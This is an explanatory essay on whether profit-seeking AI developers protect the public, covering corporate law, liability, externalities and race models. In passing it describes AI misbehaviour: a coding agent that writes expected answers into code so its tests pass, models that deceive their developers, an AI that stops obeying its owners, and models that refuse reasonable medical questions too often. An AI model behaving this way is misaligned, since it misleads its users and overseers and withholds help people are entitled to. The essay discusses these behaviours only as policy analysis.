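# Whether for-profit AI companies can be expected to protect the public interest

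## What AI companies owe to their owners and to the public

A handful of companies train the most capable AI systems, and nearly all of these companies exist to make money. They sell access to their models, raise capital from investors and compete for the same customers. Their mistakes can hurt people who have never bought anything from them. People have long asked whether the public can expect such businesses to look after its interests, and with AI the question tends to come up in decisions like the following one.

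An AI company might finish training a new model just as a rival is about to release its own. Its safety researchers might want three more weeks of tests because early results suggest that the model could help an unskilled person break into computer networks. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's revenue was reportedly running at roughly $50 billion a year, or about $1 billion a week, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A company that delayed a release would still earn money from its older models, but it could lose the extra sales the new model would have brought in and any customers who switched to the rival in the meantime.

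If the company releases the model now, its owners and employees gain, and its customers get a better tool three weeks sooner. If someone then uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, and most of them were never customers. If the company waits, its owners lose sales and its customers get the tool three weeks later, but people like those patients are safer. Waiting protects the public very little, however, if the rival releases an equally dangerous model without testing it.

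### Owners, directors and their duties

A for-profit company may pay its profits to its owners, who in a corporation are the stockholders, also called shareholders. Each share normally carries a vote and a claim on whatever the business has left after paying its workers, suppliers and lenders. Stockholders do not run the company. Open Casebook's *The Basic Corporate Law Problem & Solutions* explains that they elect and can remove the directors, who appoint the management. The chief executive would probably decide on the three weeks of tests, but the board of directors could overrule that decision or replace the chief executive.

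Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit. In an ordinary company, the beneficiaries are the corporation and its stockholders. Each American state writes its own corporate law, and Delaware's matters most here because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all Delaware corporations. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* divides the duty into loyalty and care. Loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and not let their private interests influence their decisions. Care requires them to get the important facts before deciding and to read critically what management gives them.

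A nonprofit may also earn a surplus, but it may not distribute it to owners. Its directors must serve the purpose in its founding documents, and the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can enforce that duty. This leaves a nonprofit board freer to turn down money but makes money harder to raise. Frazier (2025) recounts in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* that OpenAI began as a nonprofit, but by 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations could not pay for the most advanced models and set up a for-profit arm that could take investors. A public benefit corporation falls between the two forms. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter.

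### How far the law requires profit

Roughly speaking, the law obliges an ordinary Delaware corporation to aim to make as much money as it can, but it rarely requires the company to choose the most profitable option in a particular decision.

A recent ruling on the goal directors must pursue concerned Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. James McRitchie, a stockholder, sued Mark Zuckerberg and the other directors. He argued that most of Meta's investors hold shares across the whole market, so their returns follow the economy, and directors who raise Meta's profits by damaging the rest of the economy hurt the stockholders they serve. The argument would apply almost unchanged to an AI company. The judge, Laster (2024), dismissed the case in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. He held that directors must seek the long-term value of the company they serve, for that company's stockholders, and have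 no duty to protect those stockholders' other investments. Laster also doubted that McRitchie's rule would do the public much good. Drawing on the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, he pointed out that an investor who owns several competing firms may gain when they all cut output and raise prices, while everyone else loses.

Courts mostly defer to directors' decisions. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted properly. It will not second-guess a decision they made in good faith and with due care, even if it turns out badly, so long as most of them had no conflicting interest in it. The standard of care is also low, since a court will normally step in only for gross negligence, which the State of Delaware describes as a drastic departure from what one would expect of a careful fiduciary. A company's charter can exempt its directors from paying damages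 even for gross negligence.

The board in the example could therefore wait the three weeks with little to fear from a lawsuit. It could reason that a break-in traced to its model would scare off business customers and attract regulators' attention. Laster wrote that directors can and should consider effects on society when they judge what will make the company valuable in the long run, since a company that becomes a pariah will not stay valuable. Miller (2023), writing in *The Journal of Corporation Law*, similarly says that directors may spend money on employees, customers or suppliers today if they hope for greater stockholder value later, and that Delaware law defers heavily to them on the means. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) sums up the position in its title. But the same deference covers a board that decides to release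 the model tomorrow, and the public cannot use the directors' duties to compel it to wait.

But once a board has decided to sell the company, it has to get the best price for the stockholders. In the 1980s the Delaware Supreme Court found that the directors of Revlon, the cosmetics company, had breached their duty by favouring a bidder who promised to support the value of notes the company had issued. By the same logic, the board of an ordinary AI company up for sale could hardly accept a lower bid because that bidder tested its models better.

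Directors also may not break the law for profit, even when the gain would exceed the fine. Some scholars of law and economics have argued that a fine is just a price, which managers may, or even should, pay when the violation is worth more. Laster rejected this view and said that a director who knowingly has the company break the law for profit is disloyal to it. Directors' obligations therefore depend heavily on what other laws require. If a statute required the three weeks of tests, the board could not lawfully weigh them against lost sales.

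Scholars still disagree about whether any of this amounts to a legal duty to maximise profit. Rhee (2018), in the *Minnesota Law Review*, observes that they almost universally call the priority of shareholders a norm but rarely call it law. According to a similar historical account on Oxford Law Blogs (2023), state courts never required managers to pursue a high share price, even during the hostile takeovers of the 1980s. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, holds instead that directors must make stockholder welfare their only end and may look after other people only as a means to it. Laster agrees with Strine, which makes Strine's view the safer reading for a Delaware company today.

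The two camps disagree less in practice than they seem to. A director who wants to spend money on safety can nearly always describe the spending as good for the company, and a court will nearly always accept that description. A director of an ordinary company takes a risk by announcing that the spending will never pay off and that the stockholders must accept it.

If judges apply so little pressure, most of it must come from elsewhere. Stockholders can vote directors out, customers can leave, and investors can refuse to put in more money, which matters a good deal to a company that spends more than it earns. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI lost $13.5 billion on its operations in a single recent quarter and was having trouble completing a $20 billion funding round. Forlini relays a report that partly blames OpenAI's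 flat revenue on the poor reception of one model, GPT-6.2. Pressure from customers does not always favour haste, since a disappointing model can also reduce sales.

### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so it does not appear in the company's accounts. Laster gives the example of a factory that can use either a cheaper process that pollutes more or a more expensive one that pollutes less. If the owners choose the cheaper process, they keep all the savings but bear only a little of the pollution, which spreads across the whole community.

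Suppose, as an invented example, that waiting three weeks for the tests would cost the company $500 million in profit, and that releasing the model without them carries a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. If the tests would remove that chance, they would prevent an expected $1 billion of damage. Society is then better off if the company waits, leaving aside what customers lose by getting the model late. (Part of the $500 million is not a loss to society, because some of the missed sales go to the rival.) But if lawsuits and lost business would make the company bear only a fifth of the damage, the tests would save it an expected $200 million, less than the $500 million they cost, and its owners do better if it releases the model without them. With these figures, waiting is better for the owners only if the company would have to bear more than half of the damage.

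Some of the benefits a company creates also don't appear in its accounts. Companies learn from one another's inventions without paying for all they learn, so a company that thinks only of profit will do less research than would be good for everyone. Similarly, if an AI company develops a better way to test models and publishes it, rivals can use the method to make their own users safer without paying the company.

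The usual remedies for externalities are regulation, taxes and subsidies. Laster calls state corporate law a poor tool for correcting them, partly because a company that disliked a strict Delaware rule could incorporate in another state.

The public interest means the interests of everyone an AI company's decisions affect, including people who never buy from it or own it. Customers and stockholders are also part of the public, so their gains count. Delaying a model that would have helped doctors treat patients harms those patients, so being slow does not by itself serve the public interest. A mission statement does not settle what the public interest is, because people disagree about how to weigh a likely small benefit against an unlikely disaster. Kahan and Rock, whom Laster quotes, ask why people who cannot agree on such problems as voters should do any better as stockholders.

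### The main developers

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, are public benefit corporations whose ordinary stockholders don't choose most of the directors, as stockholders would in a typical company. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints OpenAI's whole board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects the majority of Anthropic's board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed to sell shares to the public.

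The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek simply as for-profit companies. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became a benefit corporation in Nevada in April 2023 and gave up that status in May 2024. It now belongs to SpaceX, a Texas corporation according to SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Even in a company with an ordinary legal form, ordinary stockholders are not always in charge. According to the record before Laster, Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of Meta's stock but held a majority of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each.

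| Developer | Legal form | Who controls the board | Main source of money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation, privately held | OpenAI Foundation appoints and can replace all directors | Subscriptions and usage fees, growing advertising income, investors' capital |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, on the stock market since November 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; the founders hold 50.1% of the vote on other seats | Usage fees, mainly from businesses, then subscriptions |
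| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, whose parent Alphabet is an ordinary listed corporation | Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with a majority of votes (as of 2025) | Google's advertising |
| Meta | Ordinary listed corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, with a majority of votes (as of the 2024 ruling) | Advertising |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary listed corporation | SpaceX's stockholders, who hold two classes of shares; Elon Musk runs the company | SpaceX's computing leases, software and satellite internet |
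| DeepSeek | Ordinary for-profit company, privately held, in China | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng (as of 2025) | Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer (as of 2025) |

The last column bears on how much a three-week delay would hurt each company. Anthropic's revenue comes from its models. Usage fees made up about 80% of it in the first half of 2026 and subscriptions the rest, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising, so a late model threatens their income less directly. SpaceX falls in between. Its AI business brought in $7.6 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*), out of total revenue of $14.6 billion (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*). But the $7.6 billion includes rent from computers that SpaceX leases to others, which does not depend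 on when xAI releases its next model.

### Four views

People disagree about how AI companies will act when safety costs money. Some hold that self-interest already makes the companies careful, because an accident would lose them customers, investors and staff. Others think that profit and competition leave the public underprotected, since the company collects the gains from moving fast while other people bear much of the harm. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic have bet that a company can put a mission first if people not chosen by its investors can overrule them. Still others would prefer that nonprofits, universities or governments build the most powerful systems, so that the people deciding on safety tests have no stockholders to pay.

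## The case that self-interest makes companies careful

A company that hurts people can lose customers, pay damages and attract stricter rules, so it has selfish reasons to avoid hurting them. Some people go as far as to say that companies are primarily organizations for reducing risk. They think a large business spends much of its effort preventing serious failures, and that people who expect AI companies to be reckless misunderstand how companies work. If they are right, the board in the earlier example will often wait three weeks for the safety tests because waiting is in the company's financial interest, whether or not its executives are kind.

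### How harm comes back to the company

A hospital or bank that pays for an AI model wants correct answers and wants its secrets kept. If a model does badly on either, the customer will pay less or buy from someone else. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, set out the standard economic reasoning in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). If buyers know how safe each product is and care about it, an unsafe product sells for less or doesn't sell. It also hurts the seller's reputation and may lead to lawsuits and burdensome new regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has reason to consider those losses before releasing a product.

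Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) counts a dozen lawsuits already filed against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and a public nuisance. Even a company that wins such a case has to pay lawyers and endure bad publicity. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI providers, argues that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much to regulate AI companies while governments debate new rules, though he has an interest in saying so.

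Insurers can apply pressure before an accident by charging a careless company more or refusing to cover it. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* names insurers, large purchasers and investors as groups that could build safety into their dealings with AI companies. RAND offers this as a recommendation, which suggests that much of this pressure does not exist yet.

A good brand lets a company charge more, and one scandal can damage it. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo estimated that damage from how firms' share prices moved when British financial regulators announced penalties against them. The firms' reputational losses, meaning the fall in their market value beyond the fine itself, were typically nearly nine times the size of the fine. A fine that is small next to a company's profits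 may therefore come with a much larger loss in market value.

Managers have their own reasons to be careful. An investor can own shares in a hundred companies and tolerate the failure of one, but a chief executive has one job and one professional reputation. An employee who approves a disastrous release may permanently damage their reputation, while few people will remember who approved a release that went well. Large companies respond to this fear by hiring lawyers and compliance officers who can delay a product and who gain little if it comes out early.

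The Financial Times' *AI companies are just companies* argues that this caution cannot last, because AI has attracted so much money from people who want high returns that investors will push "excessively cautious executives" aside. It predicts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei of Anthropic would lose his job if he displeased investors. That prediction is too confident, since investors do not choose most of the directors at either company, though they can refuse to put in more money. The column's general point about incentives is stronger, because managers can also be blamed for releasing a model late and losing customers to a rival, and fear of that blame can make them hurry.

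The drug industry gives this argument some support. Drug companies also gain from being first to market, yet they don't compete by cutting back on safety. Askell and her co-authors suggest that the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces already make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. So profit-seeking companies can make products carefully, but drug companies do so under a good deal of law.

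### Alignment as something customers buy

Alignment is the work of making an AI system do what its developers and users intend. Some people argue that a company has to get good at it to sell anything. Few businesses would buy an assistant that leaks personal information, or a coding agent (an AI system that carries out programming tasks on its own) that makes a program pass its tests by writing the expected answers into the code. The more work customers hand over to AI, the more these failures harm them. Supporters expect most of the money to come from agents that do office work, where buyers care much more about obedience and accuracy than whether the product is fun to use.

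Anthropic's growth is the usual evidence. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reports that Salesforce, a business software company, began working more closely with Anthropic partly because its customers pushed for it. Those customers, especially in finance and health care, thought Anthropic's model Claude was more secure than its competitors. "Businesses value trust and reliability," Amodei told Kahn. According to figures the companies gave investors in summer 2025, Anthropic earned $3.1 billion from businesses that build its models into their own products, while OpenAI, a much larger company, earned $2.9 billion.

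Most of the customers in Kahn's article, however, chose Claude because it did the job better. Figma, a design software company, liked the code it wrote. Microsoft preferred it for spreadsheets and presentations. Novo Nordisk, the drug maker, used it to cut the time needed to compile clinical trial reports from at least 12 weeks to about 10 or 15 minutes. Anthropic's executives say that reliability and safety are practically inseparable, and that may be true for a bank that wants correct answers. But a model that follows instructions perfectly can still help a customer hurt someone else.

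Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, extends the argument to the values of AI systems. He expects market forces and regulation to shape those values more than developers' personal views do, because companies that ignore what customers want usually lose to competitors, and laws limit them all. Barnett thinks these forces already shaped products such as GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and sees no strong reason for that to change as AI becomes more general. If he is right, the public should worry less about whether Altman is a good person and more about market structure and law.

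Barnett concedes that training the best models costs so much that only a few companies may be able to do it, which would weaken customers' threat to leave. He also assumes that engineers will have solved the technical problem of making an AI follow anyone's values at all. This sets aside much of what safety researchers worry about, so his argument is mainly about whom a controllable AI will serve.

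The economist Robin Hanson thinks the market will deal with the control problem too. In a passage reproduced in *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023), he predicts that many organisations will offer many AIs of similar ability, and that law and competition will push them all towards civil, lawful behaviour. He argues that when an AI turns out to have the wrong values, its makers and their customers suffer most of the harm, so both have good reason to test and monitor it. He grants that companies sometimes pollute, or cheat customers in ways the customers can't see, but he considers such cases rare.

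In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson argues that if an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them to waiting passengers, the taxi firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole company and stopped listening to its investors could do more damage, but Hanson compares this to a coup by human managers, which owners already know how to guard against. He adds that one firm's loss of control poses little threat to other firms. Cars, planes and nuclear plants, however, can hurt bystanders, so for these he would rely on owners having enough liability insurance.

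Much of this argument depends on AI improving gradually. Hanson doubts that one system could leap far ahead of all the others, because he finds few such leaps in the history of technology. With gradual progress, companies would lose money on small accidents and learn from them before a large accident became possible. If one failure could do more damage than any insurer could pay for, his answer for cars and planes would no longer work. His examples also mostly involve owners losing control of an AI. But a company could keep full control of a model and sell it to someone who uses it to attack a hospital, and the patients would bear most of the harm.

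Other defenders rely more on the public than on customers. They say that no society would let a company deploy a system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity, so a company that wants to win the race must learn to show that its most powerful system is safe. They point to covid: most people seemed unconcerned in February 2020, and a few weeks later much of the world was in lockdown. A similar shift could well happen with AI. But governments would then be forcing the companies to be careful, and would have to recognise the danger before the system was released.

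### Seeming safe and being safe

Customers can only pay for the safety they can see. A buyer can check whether a coding agent finished a task, but not how it would behave in a situation that nobody has tried. Askell and her co-authors compare this to aviation software, whose safety consumers can't judge directly either. A company may therefore earn as much from a model that merely seems safe as from one that is safe. Training away the embarrassing behaviour that users post online may also be much cheaper than finding out what caused it. Critics worry most that companies will neglect research into whether models deceive their developers, since customers are unlikely to complain about deception they haven't noticed. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, imagines companies that test their systems because they need some level of safety to sell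 them, but a catastrophe still follows.

Defenders can reply that a false appearance of safety is hard to keep up. Kahn reports that Anthropic alone had more than 300,000 business customers by late 2025, all trying its models on their own problems. Outside organisations also run safety benchmarks, and Kahn says the results agreed with customers who found Claude more secure. A company that faked safety would have to fool all of them for years, and it would lose a great deal when one of them found out.

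The reply works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error once in every million tasks. A customer who gives it 100,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of seeing the error. The developer handles billions of tasks for all its customers, so its records would contain thousands of examples. If it knew how to recognise them, it could know far more about the danger than any buyer does. But if the fault appeared only when the model got an unusual opportunity, such as control of a power grid, even the developer might have no examples until it was too late.

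A developer that finds such a fault may also prefer to keep quiet about it. Fortune (2026) compares Anthropic's public warnings about AI with airlines' decision to stop using the word "safe" because it made passengers think of crashes. Anthropic's audience of engineers, safety researchers, business buyers and investors has responded well to the warnings. A company with more nervous customers could decide that publishing a worrying test result would hurt its brand more than the fault itself would.

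### The company's risk and everyone else's

Self-interest gives a company a reason to reduce its risk of losing money, but it can do that without reducing the risk the public cares about, which is that people get hurt. To protect the company, its lawyers might add a warning to the product, write a contract that makes customers responsible for whatever an agent does, or advise engineers not to put their worries in writing.

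Self-interest can also make a company more careful than the public would like. A model that gives bad medical advice may put the company in the news. When a model refuses to answer a reasonable medical question, the patient loses something useful, but reporters are unlikely to write about it, so a company that thinks only of its own risk will make its model refuse too often.

In the three-week example, waiting paid only if the company would have to bear more than half of the damage from an accident. How much it would bear depends on four conditions:

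- Someone notices the harm.
- The victims, or people acting for them, can respond by leaving, suing or getting a regulator to act.
- They can trace the harm to the company.
- The company can pay.

The probabilities of the first three conditions multiply. Suppose there is an 80% chance that anyone notices the harm, a 50% chance that the victims can then respond, and a 50% chance that they can then show the company was responsible. The company pays in 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20% of cases, so it expects to bear a fifth of the damage, and its owners do better if it skips the tests.

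The fourth condition limits a company's possible loss to what the company is worth, even if it is certain to lose in court. For a company worth $40 billion, a 1 in 100 chance of losing everything costs its owners $400 million on average, which is less than the $500 million they give up by waiting.

Economists have long recognised the legal part of this problem. Steven Shavell's 1984 paper *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* compares lawsuits with safety rules as ways to prevent accidents. Two of the four factors he considers are that whoever causes harm may be unable to pay for all of it and may never be sued. Victims are less likely to sue when the harm is hard to trace or is spread across so many people that each loses little.

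Reputation has a similar limit. The British study found large reputational losses when firms had wronged their customers or investors, but none when they had wronged third parties. An earlier version (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2011) found that share prices, if anything, rose slightly when a regulator announced a fine for harm to third parties. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) found much the same for pollution. Share prices fell when the violations became public, but on average the firms suffered no significant loss of reputation. In that study's more recent data, legal penalties were higher in dollars but smaller relative to the companies' value.

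These studies cover finance and pollution, and AI companies might be more sensitive to their reputations because they compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a good deal about harm to strangers and could leave. Still, the results count against Hanson's argument, because they suggest that a company's reputation does little to protect people who don't trade with the company.

Customers who want safe products for themselves sometimes protect bystanders too. Askell and her co-authors mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens that might have had faulty brakes. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver, so a driver who insists on good brakes also makes pedestrians safer. Many AI faults are similar. An agent that ignores instructions, for example, is bad for the customer and for anyone else it affects. But customers don't protect others when they want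 the ability that causes the harm, as when a criminal pays for a model that can break into a hospital's computers and patients are hurt.

Outsiders can protect themselves if the law gives them a claim. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors over its use of pirated books. Copyright law let the authors sue even if they weren't customers, and Anthropic had enough money to settle. Kahn writes that a loss in court might have bankrupted it. Yet the risk of a suit hadn't stopped Anthropic from using the books, even though it had made caution part of its identity.

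### Four harms

The four conditions give very different results for different kinds of harm.

| Harm | Does someone notice? | Can the victims respond? | Can they trace it? | Can the company pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A coding agent deletes a customer's files | Yes, usually soon | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Customer data leaks | Often, though perhaps months later | Customers can, other people less easily | Sometimes | Usually |
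| A chatbot gradually weakens a user's judgement | Rarely | Only if they notice | Rarely | Yes, in most single cases |
| A catastrophe | Yes | Perhaps not | Perhaps | No |

Self-interest does most to make a company careful in the case of the deleted files, because the customer finds out quickly, has a record of what the agent did, and can switch to another company. The two sides may argue over whether the customer should have given the agent access to those files, but the company will want to fix the problem either way, even if no regulator requires it.

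The case is less clear for data leaks. Suppose an AI company leaks records that a clinic gave it. The clinic can cancel its contract, and other clinics will hear about it, so the company has good reason to invest in security. Patients are less able to hold the company accountable. They never chose it, and a patient who falls victim to fraud a year later may not know which of many leaks was to blame. If the company discovers the leak first, it may also be tempted to say nothing unless the law requires disclosure.

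Gradual harm to users' judgement could escape nearly every check on companies. A user might ask a chatbot about each decision, hear that most of their ideas are good, and slowly stop checking them. They may never notice the change, and they may like the product more because of it. Even if they did notice, they would struggle to prove that the chatbot was the cause. The lawsuits against OpenAI mostly allege acute harm, such as a death or severe distress, which gives a court a particular event to examine. Amodei told Kahn that companies that depend on consumers' attention have an incentive to make their products addictive. He runs a competitor that sells mainly to businesses, but his reasoning applies here because the company earns money from the user's reliance on the chatbot and doesn't pay for the harm.

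In a catastrophe, everyone would notice the harm, but the other conditions might not hold. Many of the victims might be dead. If an attacker had used several companies' models and some textbooks to make a biological weapon, investigators might never establish how much any one model had helped. No company could pay for the damage, and LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, points out that nobody could enforce a judgment after a disaster too large to insure. It proposes making developers pay extra for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Even Hanson, a leading defender of competition and liability, has suggested a similar rule for AI that suddenly becomes powerful.

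The people who run AI companies would suffer in a catastrophe too, so they have a reason to be careful even without pressure from customers or courts. But they also stand to gain far more than most people from taking the risk. An executive offered a billion dollars might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills everyone, much as some people accept dangerous jobs for high pay. With about eight billion people alive, that chance means eight million expected deaths, nearly all among people who would get none of the money.

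## The case that profit and competition leave the public underprotected

Critics of the AI companies can accept that a profit-seeking business will fix an agent that deletes its customers' files. They worry about larger dangers, where a company may correctly weigh its own gains and losses and still take a risk that the public would refuse. They also argue that competition, pressure from investors and wishful thinking lead companies to take more risk than is good even for their owners.

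### A company can lose only what it has

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and its AI has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. A precaution costing $20 billion a year would halve that chance.

The precaution costs $20 billion and removes a 0.5% chance of losing $10 trillion, so society avoids $50 billion of expected harm and comes out $30 billion ahead. But the company can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so its owners avoid an expected loss of only $5 billion. Because that is less than the precaution costs, a company that considers only its owners will decline to take it.

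Economists call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Even if every victim sued and won, a company worth less than $4 trillion would decline the precaution.

A judgment-proof company also has little reason to limit a disaster that it can't prevent. Suppose the $20 billion instead paid for emergency measures that left the chance of disaster at 1% but cut the harm from $10 trillion to $5 trillion. The expected harm to society would again fall by $50 billion, but the owners would gain nothing, because they lose the whole company if disaster strikes either way.

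How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI is. With these figures, the company and the public disagree only about precautions that cost between $5 billion and $50 billion a year, because the company will pay for anything cheaper and anything more expensive isn't worth buying. If the yearly chance of disaster were 1 in 100,000, they would disagree only about precautions that cost between $5 million and $50 million a year, and a large company might well spend that much just to look responsible.

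Companies also have too little reason to prevent some harms that they could easily afford to compensate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. The harm falls on the person in the image rather than on the customer, who gets what they wanted.

### A race to be first

Competition doesn't always make products less safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several firms build products on it. It finds that competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but that the model's provider may still invest too little, because others get part of the benefit of a safer model without paying for it.

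The leading AI companies are providers of this kind. Critics think they are also competing for something more valuable than this year's customers, which is to be first with an AI far more powerful than today's. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of such a race:

- There are *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
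- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins. At *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

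Enmity between companies can represent how much each loses by coming second. A team gains little by skimping on safety when skill mostly decides the race (large µ), but when µ is small, skimping can easily decide who wins.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. The calculation is easiest when no team knows any capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same *s*, and one considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount *d*. Its chance of winning rises by *d*/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, because the winner's AI works with probability *s* and the team then prefers its own success by *e*. The higher chance of winning therefore raises its expected payoff by *dse*/µ. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut adds *d*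 to the chance of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by *d*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, they take every precaution.

With µ = 1, the formulas for all three information cases give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
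| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and more teams nearly always make it more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large, meaning that capability matters much more than skimping on safety. Only weak teams then skimp, and a weak team seldom beats many others. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak can win only by skimping on safety, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to skimp to stay ahead.

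People who trust the leading companies often reply that a leader with a comfortable margin can be careful. The model supports this: when all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, so a lead of 0.5 with an enmity of 1 gives a safety of 0.5. But large leads are rare in a crowded race. With µ = 1, the average lead is a third when there are two teams, but only a sixth when there are five.

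Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes a similar argument about countries in an essay quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). He argues that democracies can slow down only as much as American companies' lead over Chinese ones allows, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed any further.

The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes everything. Today several companies sell models of similar quality and customers can switch between them, so coming second is still valuable and enmity should be well below 1. The assumption would become more realistic if AI could do most AI research, because a small lead might then grow quickly. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says the companies believe they could be close to that point.

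Armstrong and his co-authors also assume that teams choose their level of safety once and can't react to each other, that each added bit of safety slows a team by the same amount, and that no customer or regulator punishes a careless team. On the other hand, they leave out harm to bystanders, which would be an additional reason to worry. The teams in their model race even though they treat a disaster as a total loss for themselves.

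People seem to behave somewhat like the teams in the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind all led to unsafe choices, and participants' taste for risk alone did not explain the pattern. A laboratory game is very different from running a company, but if the same holds there, replacing a reckless chief executive with a cautious one would help less than people hope.

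### A shared interest in avoiding disaster

No AI company wants a catastrophe, and an accident at one would probably bring strict rules for all of them. According to a comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant. Companies might therefore slow down together without being forced to.

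*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when competing AI companies would race and when they would slow down. In the model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both face some risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing can't last, because each company does better by slowing when the other does. At levels in between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

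A shared interest in avoiding disaster can be enough to make companies stop racing, but the companies in this model care only about losing their own profits. If the public would lose ten times as much as the companies in a disaster, some risks will be low enough for the companies to race but high enough for the public to want them to stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would slow down more readily if they counted some of the public's losses.

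Slowing down together also requires companies to see what their rivals are doing. If a company can hide its newest models, it can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Racing to Ruin* that two rational companies may race until disaster strikes if each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped. The same may happen if each thinks the other is likely to be a company that never stops.

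Armstrong and his co-authors, by contrast, find that information makes a race more dangerous, but teams in their model choose only once, so they can use information only to decide when to gamble. Real companies make decisions every week and can respond to a rival's restraint with their own, so Fudenberg and Koh are the better guide on this point.

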